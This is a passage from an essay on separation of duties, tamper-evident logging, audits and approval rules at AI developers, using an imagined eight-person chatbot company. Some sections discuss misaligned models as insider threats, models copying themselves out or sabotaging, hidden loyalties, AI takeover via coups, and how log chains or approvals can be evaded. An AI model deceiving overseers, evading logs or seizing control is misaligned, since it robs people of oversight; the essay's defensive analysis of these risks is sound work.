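The right to switch logging off is the easiest to overlook. An event that was never logged doesn't even leave the gap in numbering that a deletion can. NIST expects organizations to let some people change what the system logs (AU-12(3)), for legitimate reasons such as saving space or watching a particular threat more closely. When logging fails, another control, AU-5, requires an alert, and one of its enhancements calls for shutting down all or part of the system. Shutting down a chatbot for this reason would be excessive, but it makes sense for a company to refuse all requests to copy model weights until it can record the copying.

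Earlier, the team had the training engineer approve changes to the logging of classifier flags. She should not also approve changes to the logging of training runs, because she would be deciding how much of her own work to record. The product lead can approve those changes instead.

### Why the people in the log must not control it

NIST's main rule on this, AU-9, requires an organization to protect audit records and logging tools from unauthorized access, modification and deletion, and to alert someone when it detects any of these. Because the basic control covers only unauthorized actions, it does little to stop an administrator who is authorized to manage the log from removing an entry about himself.

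Three enhancements to NIST's control AU-9 limit what privileged users can do to the logs. AU-9(4) lets only a chosen subset of them manage the logging, because, according to NIST, privileged users whom the system audits may block the audit or change its records. AU-9(6) gives chosen users read-only access, so that they can't delete records to cover up malicious activity. AU-9(5) requires two people to authorize moving or deleting audit information. NIST waives the second approval in public-safety and environmental emergencies, though deleting a log seems unlikely to help end one.

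Few organizations have to adopt the two-person rule, AU-9(5). FedRAMP, the US programme that sets security requirements for cloud services used by federal agencies, has three baselines. According to FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)*, all three include the basic AU-9, and Classes C and D also restrict who may manage the logging, but none includes AU-9(5). A cloud provider could meet even Class D, which has the longest list of requirements, and still let one administrator delete log records alone.

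Append-only storage can enforce the rule without relying on anyone's consent. It accepts new entries but has no command for changing or removing old ones before a set date. The company can strengthen it by including in each entry a fingerprint of the previous one, like the fingerprints that identify an approved model. Suppose entry 51 records that the release engineer switched off a check. If she later edits that entry, its fingerprint will no longer match the one stored in entry 52, and anyone who recomputes the fingerprints will find the mismatch.

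An engineer who controls the whole log could rewrite entry 52 and every later entry to match. She could also delete the most recent entries, because the rest would still form a valid chain. To prevent this, the company can send the latest fingerprint to a separate system every hour. She can then rewrite only the entries recorded since the last fingerprint was sent.

Among physical media, NIST distinguishes write-once discs, which no one can rewrite, from tapes and memory sticks with a write-protection switch that anyone holding them can turn off. Append-only storage in software has the same weakness as the tapes if its administrator can lift the restriction. NIST also suggests keeping the records on a physically separate system, so that someone who breaks into the audited system doesn't get the records as well.

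At the eight-person company, every member of the team appears in the logs, including the log auditor, whose searches and exports the system should record. Someone outside the team, perhaps in finance, should administer the log storage. The log auditor can then read all the logs but not delete them, and the product lead can review what the auditor has read.

None of this makes the entries true or complete. NIST points out that the write-once rule protects a record only after it reaches the audit trail. A program that leaves out certain actions will still produce an unbroken chain. The company can test for this by making a harmless change every day and checking that an entry for it appears.

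### Who reads users' conversations

A person has to read some conversations. Automated tests missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o. When Anthropic's model flagged suspicious transcripts from the contractor platforms, staff had to read them to judge whether anyone had been seeking a weapon. But people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and most would not expect a stranger to read what they wrote.

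The two aims conflict over storage as well. A staff log is most useful if nobody can delete it, but users expect to be able to delete their conversations. OpenAI deletes chats within 30 days of a user clearing them, unless it has already separated them from the account or must keep them for security or legal reasons. A company can meet both demands by keeping conversation text out of its staff log. The log would keep a permanent record that a certain reviewer opened conversation 8,114 on Tuesday for a certain case, even after the conversation was deleted.

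OpenAI's rules for its consumer products allow a limited number of authorized staff and outside contractors to read users' content. They may do so to investigate abuse or a security incident, help a user, fix a fault in the product, handle legal matters or, if the user hasn't opted out, improve OpenAI's models. Readers must have a need to know and must first complete security and privacy training. OpenAI says it will "monitor and log all access to user content".

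Improving the models is the hardest of these purposes to check. A reader investigating abuse or answering a complaint should have a case number, which an auditor can compare with the conversation the reader opened. But a reader improving a model could plausibly justify opening almost any conversation from a user who hasn't opted out.

Anthropic has a stricter default for its consumer products. Its employees cannot read conversations unless the user agrees to share them when giving feedback or a review is needed to enforce its usage policy. In the second case, only designated members of its Trust & Safety team may read them, again on a need-to-know basis.

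Separate protections apply when users let Anthropic train on their chats. According to *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, the company removes the link to the user's ID before anyone reviews the data, and only a small number of people involved in training have access. A chat can still identify its author if she has mentioned her name and workplace, so Anthropic also uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive details.

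Google's catalogue is less specific. It tells companies to handle prompts and logs in line with users' consent and to minimize internal access to data, but leaves them to decide which employees may read a conversation, for what reasons, and what record to keep of the access. The catalogue is advice to the industry, not a policy for Gemini, Google's own chatbot.

The companies also differ in who can see the record of access. OpenAI says it keeps one, but users cannot check what it contains. Anthropic offers eligible organizations a feature called *Access Transparency*, which adds an entry to an organization's activity feed each time an Anthropic employee views that organization's retained data. The entry includes a code for the reason, which can only be safety review or incident response.

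This separates duties because the reader and the person who checks on the reader work for different companies. A customer who sees six views in a week with no known incident can ask why. But Anthropic's software still writes the entries, so the customer would not learn of an employee who reached the data by a route the software doesn't cover. The feature records views by humans. When Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search eleven months of contractors' messages, the model read far more than any employee could, but a record limited to human views would presumably show only the transcripts that staff opened afterwards.

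The eight-person company can do something similar. Suppose reviewers open 300 conversations a week and the log auditor checks a random 10 per cent of these views. A reviewer who looks up five friends has about a 41 per cent chance of having at least one of those views checked (1 − 0.9⁵). Software could do better by comparing every view with the list of open cases and sending the auditor only those that don't match. To avoid a check, the reviewer would then have to invent a case, which would leave more evidence.

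The system should also record what the reviewer searched for. If she searches for her ex-husband's name, that is suspicious even if she never opens a result. NIST includes this kind of logging as an option for data that identifies people (AU-12(4)), but none of FedRAMP's baselines requires it.

### Seeing patterns without reading chats

Staff can answer many questions about conversations without reading them. If the product lead wants to know how often people ask the chatbot for medical advice, a count is enough.

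Anthropic's Clio system removes identifying details from conversations and combines them, keeping general patterns and leaving out private ones. It reports a pattern only if enough conversations share it, and an automated check then looks for anything that might identify a person or a small group of customers. When Anthropic uses Clio for research or to study overall use of its products, its employees have no access to the raw conversations.

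Suppose the chatbot company sets the minimum at 50 users. If 4,000 people ask about back pain this month, the product lead sees a group called "back pain" with a rough total. If three people ask about a rare disease, he sees no group for it, because in a small town the disease alone might identify them.

The minimum group size should be based on the number of people, not just conversations. Otherwise one patient who asks about her rare disease 50 times would count as a group by herself. The company also has to limit how often staff can request a new report. If one report covers all customers and the next leaves out a single firm, anyone can subtract one from the other and learn what that firm's employees asked about.

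The minimum group size that protects a lone patient's privacy also hides rare misuse. If one user in a million is trying to build a weapon, his conversations don't belong to any group large enough to report. A method like this can show that a certain kind of misuse is growing, or that a new prompt has made the chatbot more flattering to thousands of people. It can't replace classifiers that flag individual conversations, or the reviewers who read the flagged conversations.

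Limiting analysts to summaries that each cover at least 50 conversations moves the sensitive access from the analysts to the engineers who maintain the system. The software has to process the original conversations, so an engineer who could lower the minimum from 50 to one could read summaries of individual chats. Changing that minimum needs the same approval as changing a safeguard classifier.

### What the laws require companies to disclose

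All the readers described so far work for the company or its customers. An outsider usually starts with documents, which can describe a rule that nobody follows.

Suppose the chatbot company's handbook requires two people to approve every copy of the weights. During an outage last year, the tools engineer let the release engineer's account skip the check, and nobody removed the exception. Most of the staff believe the rule is in force.

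Two American state laws would get the handbook's version into the open. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Delaney and colleagues describe their texts as substantially identical. Each requires developers of frontier models to publish, with any necessary redactions, a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This includes the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". Developers must also report on these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. (California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a team of eight would probably escape it, but a large developer can have the same forgotten exception.)

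A developer must comply with the plan it describes. If the published framework includes the two-person rule, the exception puts the company in breach of the law, which gives staff a reason to look for the exception. The laws do much less to help anyone else find it, because the regulator receives the company's own account, and whoever writes that account may rely on the handbook.

Appendix 4.4 of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign the code to "protect against insider threats", including models that copy themselves outside the company's systems or commit sabotage. Signatories must also describe to the European AI Office the security measures they have implemented and how they use each model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Companies that haven't signed must show by other means that they comply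 with the AI Act, and it is unclear whether the Act itself covers internal use.

A description of implemented measures is slightly better evidence than a description of a policy, because the author has to claim that the measure is running. But the AI Office could not tell from the text alone whether the author had asked the release engineer for proof or copied the sentence from the handbook.

Incident reports can reveal facts that are missing from a company's description of its rules. Under SB 53, a company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if people could soon be killed or badly hurt. The European code allows between two and 15 days, depending on severity. If someone stole the weights through the exception, the investigation would probably uncover it, but only after the theft and only if the company noticed. The earliest of the intrusions that Anthropic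 disclosed in July 2026 had gone unnoticed for about three months.

### Counting the people with access

In an April 2026 proposal written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies give regulators numbers as well as descriptions. Companies would report roughly how many employees and contractors have each kind of access to their most capable or risky internal models, including sending requests to a model, fine-tuning it and accessing its weights. This would also cover access to the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. Companies would separately report how many people can use versions with reduced safety filters.

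The report would also explain who qualifies for each kind of access, whether the company logs every interaction with the models, whether it searches those logs for unusual behaviour, and which sensitive operations need more than one person's approval. It would list cases in which staff ignored security rules, even if they meant no harm.

Access counts are harder to copy from a handbook than written policies are. If a company reports 12 people with access to the weights in March and 60 in June, a regulator can ask what changed. When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it had reduced the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems, it gave no totals, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the reduction was large. A regulator who received regular counts could have.

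However, the chatbot company's count wouldn't reveal its problem. The release engineer is rightly on the list of people who may copy the weights, but the list doesn't show that she can copy them alone. The count would also leave out an engineer who has no permission to read the weights but can edit a program that has it. To be useful, the figures have to include everyone who could reach the weights through a program, and separate those who need a colleague's approval from those who don't.

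In their proposal, Delaney and colleagues also ask for the results of insider penetration tests, in which testers try to do what a dishonest employee might. These results are more likely to expose the exception, because a tester with the release engineer's account would copy the weights without approval on the first attempt.

They recommend sending all this to regulators in a confidential annex, except the report on misbehaving AI systems, which is more suitable for the public. They argue that details of access rules, monitoring and vetting could guide a malicious insider, and that companies rarely publish penetration tests for the same reason.

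The argument for confidentiality is persuasive for the details, because an employee who knows which behaviour triggers an alarm can avoid it. It is weaker for the totals, since knowing that about 40 people can access the weights hardly helps anyone steal them. A company could publish the totals as ranges and keep the rest confidential. Otherwise the check depends entirely on the regulator, and Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that reports are of little use if regulators lack the capacity to assess them.

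The proposal also sets a high threshold for new reports. A new prompt or a single new tool does not require one by itself, although a company may mention it in the next quarterly report. This is sensible because a company might make such changes every day. But one edited prompt can cause a serious failure, as happened with Grok, so a quarterly report can't replace a second person's approval at the time of the change.

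### What an auditor could find

An auditor can go beyond a company's own account by examining its systems and questioning its staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts with access to confidential information audit leading AI companies. The auditors would examine the whole organization, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions, and publish conclusions that others could rely on.

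Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Could it expose a paper rule? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks of work, mostly with the company's own statements | Not if the documents are consistent |
| AAL-2 | Months of work, mostly with direct evidence | Yes, in the areas examined |
| AAL-3 | Years of monitoring, with full information about the company's activities | Yes, in most cases |
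| AAL-4 | Logs that reveal tampering, several audit teams and inspections at short notice | Yes, even if the company tries to hide it |

At AAL-1 an auditor might compare the chatbot company's handbook with its published framework and find that they agree. Brundage and colleagues warn that such an audit cannot detect gaps between documentation and practice. They still recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI, because it can find dangerous abilities in a model and obvious failures in its safeguards.

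The forgotten exception is the kind of negligence that AAL-2 should catch. One sample conclusion at this level is that the auditors "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". For the weights, an auditor could check the log of copies for two approvals on each copy.

The auditor's method greatly affects whether she finds the exception that lets the release engineer copy files without approval. Suppose the log records 100 copies, two of which the engineer made alone. If the auditor examines 20 at random, she has about a 36 per cent chance of including at least one of the two. If the engineer has never used the exception, the records will show no problem however many the auditor reads. Watching the engineer try to copy a file without approval would expose the exception in a minute, as would asking her when she last had to wait for a colleague.

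An AAL-2 audit can miss problems in systems that the auditors didn't examine, and it assumes that the company isn't deceiving them. If staff can edit the log of copies before handing it over, they can make every copy appear to have two approvals. The protections in AU-9 therefore help outsiders as much as colleagues, and AAL-4 requires tamper-evident logs throughout the company's infrastructure.

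Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-4 infeasible at the time. They thought AAL-3 might become possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon. They estimated, though very uncertainly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, which can easily afford it.

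An auditor's findings can also go out of date within days. The release engineer's exception might be gone during the audit and back a week later, after another outage. Brundage and colleagues suggest that findings should lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true. They would review governance once or twice a year, look at releases and training runs as they happen, and monitor fast-changing settings continuously. The eight-person company could keep checking its two-person rule by having a program attempt an unapproved copy every day and report the result to both the auditor and the team.

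Auditors need some of the same restrictions as employees, since they read confidential records and may work for several competing companies. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists controls that other industries use, including temporary accounts that expire automatically, least privilege, separation of duties and a record of which files each outsider opened.

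That record creates a last conflict over who may read a log. If the release engineer can see which files the auditor has opened, she can work out what the auditor will ask about next and make it look better beforehand. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments that prevent a company from observing or influencing the tests. But the company has a fair reason to want to know whether an auditor has copied its secrets. It could give the record to someone outside the audited teams, who could open it during the audit only if there were evidence of a leak.

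## Where divided duties fail

### Approvals that nobody reads

An auditor may find two approvals logged for every change and still not know whether either approver read the change. The second approver may be colluding with the first, but more often, probably, they are busy or trust the first approver and sign without checking. A sceptic could argue that two-person approval usually adds a second signature without a second review.

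Reliable figures on collusion are scarce because two people who collude successfully leave the same record as two honest people. Inattention is easier to measure, especially in code review, where a colleague looks at a proposed change (a pull request) before it is added to the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached it in about ten months. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

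Reviewers could not keep up. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Over the same period, the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Multiplying the human shares by the monthly averages gives a rough picture of what happened to each developer's work:

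| Pull requests per developer per month | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A human reviewer commented | 8 | 9 |
| A human approved without comment | 11 | 21 |
| No human reviewed it | 2 | 14 |

On this estimate, people commented on about as many changes as before and approved nearly all the extra ones without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled. They probably didn't read all of those as closely, although a silent approval doesn't prove inattention, since a careful reviewer may find nothing wrong.

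Lighter review did no obvious harm. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow a merged AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Reviewers may have learned which changes they could safely skim.

These rates can rule out a sudden collapse in quality, which is how He and colleagues interpret them, but they can't show that review still worked. The merge rate depends on the approval process, which the company changed late in the study when it began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. The revert rate counts only faults that somebody noticed and fixed by undoing the change, so it misses hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Both rates are close to useless for detecting sabotage, because a malicious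 change that nobody notices is merged and never reverted, just like a good one.

The problem at this company seems to have been volume more than carelessness about AI-written code. Among changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. They received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first review.

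Human review of public code has thinned similarly. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined repositories from 224 organizations involved in AI. Among ordinary contributors, people kept reviewing about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines on those changes fell to 46 per cent of their early-2024 level, and comments on AI-assisted changes fell to 36 per cent of that same level. An organization that tracked only whether somebody had reviewed each change would have missed the decline.

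Other studies of open-source projects give mixed evidence on how closely people review code written by or with AI. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it covered drew more comments on average than human ones. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI closed without any explicit review. It also found that contributors who owned little of the code got such changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. A separation rule needs the opposite, since reviewers have the most reason to check changes from people who don't know the code.

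A company can measure how attentive its approvers are by submitting requests with harmless planted faults and counting how many they catch. Even ten such requests are informative, because approvers who catch only half of all faults have about a 5 per cent chance of catching eight or more. If the approvers do badly, cutting the number of requests each person handles will probably help more than reminding them again to be careful.

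Bodkin and colleagues propose that an independent auditor pick a piece of research or code and ask the people who produced it to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, any release that depended on it would have to wait. The auditor could ask approvers the same questions. No AI company is known to have tried this, but there is some reason to expect an effect, because in a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more.

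None of this stops two people who have agreed to cheat. A company still needs to choose approvers at random to guard against them, and to require a third person for the few operations it could never undo.

### When the order comes from the top

Separation of duties may protect a company from its staff but not from its leaders, who can order an approval, replace the approver or declare an exception. Even a careful approver may sign if the chief executive tells her to.

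*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers an extreme case of this worry. Anyone who wanted to seize a country illegally has so far needed help from many people, such as soldiers and officials, and any of them could refuse. If AI systems could do that work better than human experts, a few people who controlled the systems might no longer need that help. The paper describes three dangers: leaders could build an AI workforce that is loyal to them personally, somebody could train hidden loyalties into systems that others then rely on, or a small group could keep the most powerful capabilities to itself.

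The argument applies on a smaller scale to any AI company. Two-person approval works because the job requires people, who can refuse. If a model that follows the chief executive's instructions takes over the release engineer's job, the chief executive no longer needs anyone's cooperation to carry out orders that the engineer could once have refused.

The proposed controls for AI developers extend separation of duties to the leadership. Developers would write rules that forbid their models from helping anyone seize power, and would audit the models for hidden loyalties. Internal security would have to stop even senior staff from tampering with a model. Several independent groups would have access to the most capable systems, so that no single group could use them unopposed.

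A leader who can start a training run alone can train the rules out of a model again. This is much harder where different people certify, launch and pay for the run. Sharing powerful systems also gives more people the chance to misuse them. A developer can reduce this risk, but not remove it, by letting others use a model without giving them its weights.

Models that refuse their leaders might also resist legitimate correction. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, participants considered whether a successful human coup would be evidence that AI systems do as people tell them. One replied that someone attempting a coup would have to trust AI to carry it out and couldn't easily use other people to keep the AI in check, which would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power. If so, checks on leaders and checks on models support each other more than they conflict.

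This reasoning is about future systems, and there has been no such coup to test it against. Examples of milder pressure from above are easy to find. In He and colleagues' account, the technology chief set a target for the number of merged pull requests, regardless of how thoroughly they were reviewed. Nothing in the account suggests that he told anyone to stop reading code. He and colleagues also mention that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. An approver at a company like that might reasonably wonder what would happen to her if she held up too many AI-written changes.

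At the eight-person company, the chief executive should have no account that can approve or release anything. He can request an exception to a rule in writing, with an end date, and a board member who doesn't report to him decides. Only the board should be able to shorten the list of operations that need two people. The board should also hear the reasons before anyone dismisses an approver who has recently refused a request.

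This moves the problem up to the board, whose members can defer to a chief executive as easily as an engineer can. If the chief executive also controls the board, no internal rule will constrain him for long. The company then depends on the law, outside auditors and staff who are willing to refuse his orders.

### Too few people, or too little time

A start-up with three engineers can't give six steps of a release to different people, but it can still separate duties for the few operations that it couldn't reverse, such as copying the weights or deleting logs. An outsider can act as the second person for these operations. An investor's security adviser, for example, could hold one of two keys without knowing how to train a model. For everything else, the founders can accept that one person acts alone and have someone else read the record each week.

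In a small team, one person may also be the only one with access. An approval rule that requires two people to agree doesn't help if only one of them can log in. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) lists the insider case of Terry Childs, the principal engineer of San Francisco's fibre-optic network, who had legitimate administrative access and denied the city control over parts of the network. At least two people need a working way into every critical system, even if neither may use it alone.

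Divided duties can also fail when there is too little time to get approval. Suppose the chatbot starts giving dangerous medical advice at three on a Sunday morning. Restoring the last approved prompt doesn't help, because the classifier that should catch the advice is too lenient. The safeguards engineer is on call and knows which threshold to change, but needs approval from the training engineer, who is asleep with his phone off.

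Emergency access lets her act anyway. She logs in to a special account with her own security key and writes down the reason. The system immediately alerts the whole team and one person outside it. The account lets her tighten classifiers and edit the prompt for an hour, then locks. On Monday, a colleague who wasn't involved compares the record of what she did with the reason she gave, and either approves the change in the usual way or reverses it.

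For that hour, one person holds undivided power. The company can accept this only because reviewers can undo her changes to the settings on Monday. The account must therefore not be able to copy weights, delete logs or give anyone new permissions. It also shouldn't be able to loosen a safeguard, since few emergencies require that before morning.

A bigger risk is that people use the emergency route because the normal one is slow. The company that He and colleagues studied had no emergency in the ordinary sense, but its delays show why people might be tempted. At the worst point, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a written human comment took more than about 114 hours from first commit to merging. In 2026 the figure was still about 73 hours, compared with 63 before the surge. The company regained its overall speed by letting a larger share of changes skip that kind of review.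 An engineer who faces a wait of nearly five days and has an emergency account may start to treat routine changes as emergencies.

The company should make the normal approval process fast enough that people don't want to avoid it. Suppose an engineer needs approval at night, and each eligible approver independently has a 30 per cent chance of answering. With two approvers, she reaches at least one about half the time (1 − 0.7²). With five, she reaches at least one about 83 per cent of the time. Paying one approver to be on call is more reliable than either, and most companies that run a service around the clock already pay someone to be on call to fix it.

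The team should count emergency logins and record the reason for each. If the usual reason is that nobody answered, the rota needs changing. If the same kind of change keeps recurring, it may need a pre-approved fix that one person can apply alone, such as a stricter classifier setting that the team has already tested. A month with many emergency logins and no such follow-up means that the emergency route has become the normal one.

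### A person and her agent are one party

An approval rule can fail if it requires approval from a second account rather than a second person. Suppose a prompt engineer proposes a change and her AI agent, which has its own account, approves it. The log shows two accounts, even though no second person reviewed the change.

Separation of duties calls for someone who can refuse the person submitting a change. Her own agent can't fill that role, because she can rewrite its instructions or keep asking until it agrees. The agent might still find a mistake, so she would be sensible to run it before submitting anything.

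The rule that follows is that an agent counts as the person who directs it. Simon and Zurko's history-based rule already treats all of someone's accounts as one actor, and her agents belong in the same group. In the notation of the k-of-n policy, the company should replace P(u), the permissions that person u holds, with

P\*(u) = P(u) ∪ P(a₁) ∪ … ∪ P(aₘ),

where a₁ to aₘ are all the agents that u can instruct, including any that those agents start. If the prompt engineer may edit and her agent may approve, then P\* contains both permissions, and she fails a policy that P alone would let her pass.

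An agent's permissions count as permissions of everyone who can instruct it. A shared assistant that can approve and release changes, and takes requests from the whole team, in effect gives all eight people both permissions. The company can avoid this by removing the assistant's right to approve and letting only the release engineer tell it to release.

Bodkin and colleagues use the same principle to decide who has to explain a piece of work. Whoever directed it and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, even if the work took hundreds of agent runs. An engineer therefore can't blame the agent for a bad change.

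The approver can have an agent too. If the product lead tells his agent to deal with approval requests, two people are formally involved, but perhaps neither has thought about the change. The approval should therefore require something only he can do, such as touching a physical security key. He can still ask his agent for a summary first, but unless he also reads the change, he is approving only the summary.

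Counting an agent and its user as one party determines who may approve, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent does what the user wants. Pistillo and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research, argue that models in sensitive organizations now pose an insider risk of their own, because they can use their authorized access to do harm. Most US government insider rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so they may not cover a model. Yet the War Department's GenAI.mil service has reached more than 1.3 million users, and the department's staff can create agents that work with some of its most sensitive unclassified data.

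They recommend that the government test a model in the setting where it will be deployed, monitor it continuously afterwards, and define in advance what behaviour would end its access. They also caution that misbehaviour in artificial tests doesn't necessarily carry over to deployment. Thiergart and colleagues likewise call misaligned AI a distinct insider threat, but their draft standard doesn't yet include measures specific to it.

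The agent needs its own name in the log even though it gets no vote. The log auditor can then tell its actions from the engineer's if it deletes a table that nobody asked it to delete. The access administrator can also revoke the agent's access without revoking the engineer's.

### When the second reviewer is a model

An AI reviewer that the requester can't instruct is harder to dismiss. Anthropic already uses Claude to help review routine code changes, and other companies have a strong incentive to go further as the volume of code grows. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher known as roon, who wrote that staff had "really no choice" but to have one copy of Astra read another's output.

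The case for AI reviewers is better than it was a year ago. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built a test from 1,000 past changes to 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. Reviewers had caught half of the bugs before merging, and the other half were found only afterwards. The AI reviewers were given the code as it stood at the time, without being told that it contained a bug.

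The five most important comments from the best model, Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9 per cent of the bugs, compared with 47.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier. A review by Claude Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost $2.97. A model also applies the same standard to the fortieth change of the day as to the first, and is not under pressure to please a manager.

The model found 64.2 per cent of the bugs that the original reviewers had missed, which is the most useful number for a company that wants a second reviewer. Yang and colleagues estimate that people and AI together would find 82.1 per cent of the bugs, by adding the half that people caught to 64.2 per cent of the half they missed. People were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, and the models were relatively better at severe bugs.

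However, performance dropped by up to 25.5 per cent on 800 further tasks from one large company's private code, where understanding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. An AI company's own code is probably more like that private code than like a popular public project. The test also measured only how many known bugs the models found, not how many false alarms they raised. The bugs were honest mistakes, and a reviewer that finds 72 per cent of those may do much worse at finding bugs that someone has tried to hide.

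Shared blind spots are the main reason not to treat a model as a second person. Suppose a reviewer misses 28 per cent of faults. Two such reviewers with unrelated weaknesses would both miss only about 8 per cent (0.28²), but two copies of the same model might miss nearly the same 28 per cent. If that model also wrote the code, its review may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the fault. Many of the changes in the test were made before AI agents wrote much code, so the results can't settle how well Claude reviews Claude's work. Yang and colleagues had models from three companies judge the reviews, partly because a model may favour others of its own family.

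The same weakness undermines two-person approval, which assumes that people go wrong independently. Two dishonest employees have to find each other before they can collude, but if training has given a model a harmful tendency, every copy may have it from the start, with no need to conspire. Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose. That fairly describes the harm a single insider can do, but it understates the difference when a company relies on insiders to check one another. A reviewing model from another developer would help, as long as it didn't learn the same faults from similar training data.

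AI review can also change what the human reviewer does. In a controlled study cited by Yang and colleagues, expert developers who received AI-written reviews noticed additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. At the company with the doubled output, AI review partly replaced human review. The opposite failure also occurs, as when Anthropic's staff dismissed correct warnings about training environments.

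If an AI reviewer wrongly approves a change, the company can't discipline the model or usefully ask it to take responsibility. The obvious person to hold responsible is whoever maintains the reviewer, because she writes its instructions and chooses the model. At the eight-person company, that would be the tools engineer. As with the release pipeline, maintaining the reviewer makes her an approver of everything it passes. Someone else must therefore approve edits to its instructions, and the reviewer must not give final approval to any change she makes.

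A workable compromise lets the model block any change but limits what it can approve. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go ahead without human review. The eight-person company could allow this for corrections to help pages and for small code changes that it can reverse in minutes, and have a person read a random sample of them each week. Anything that touches weights, safeguards, permissions, logs or the AI reviewer itself would go to a human approver, who should read the change and write down her own view before she opens the model's comments.
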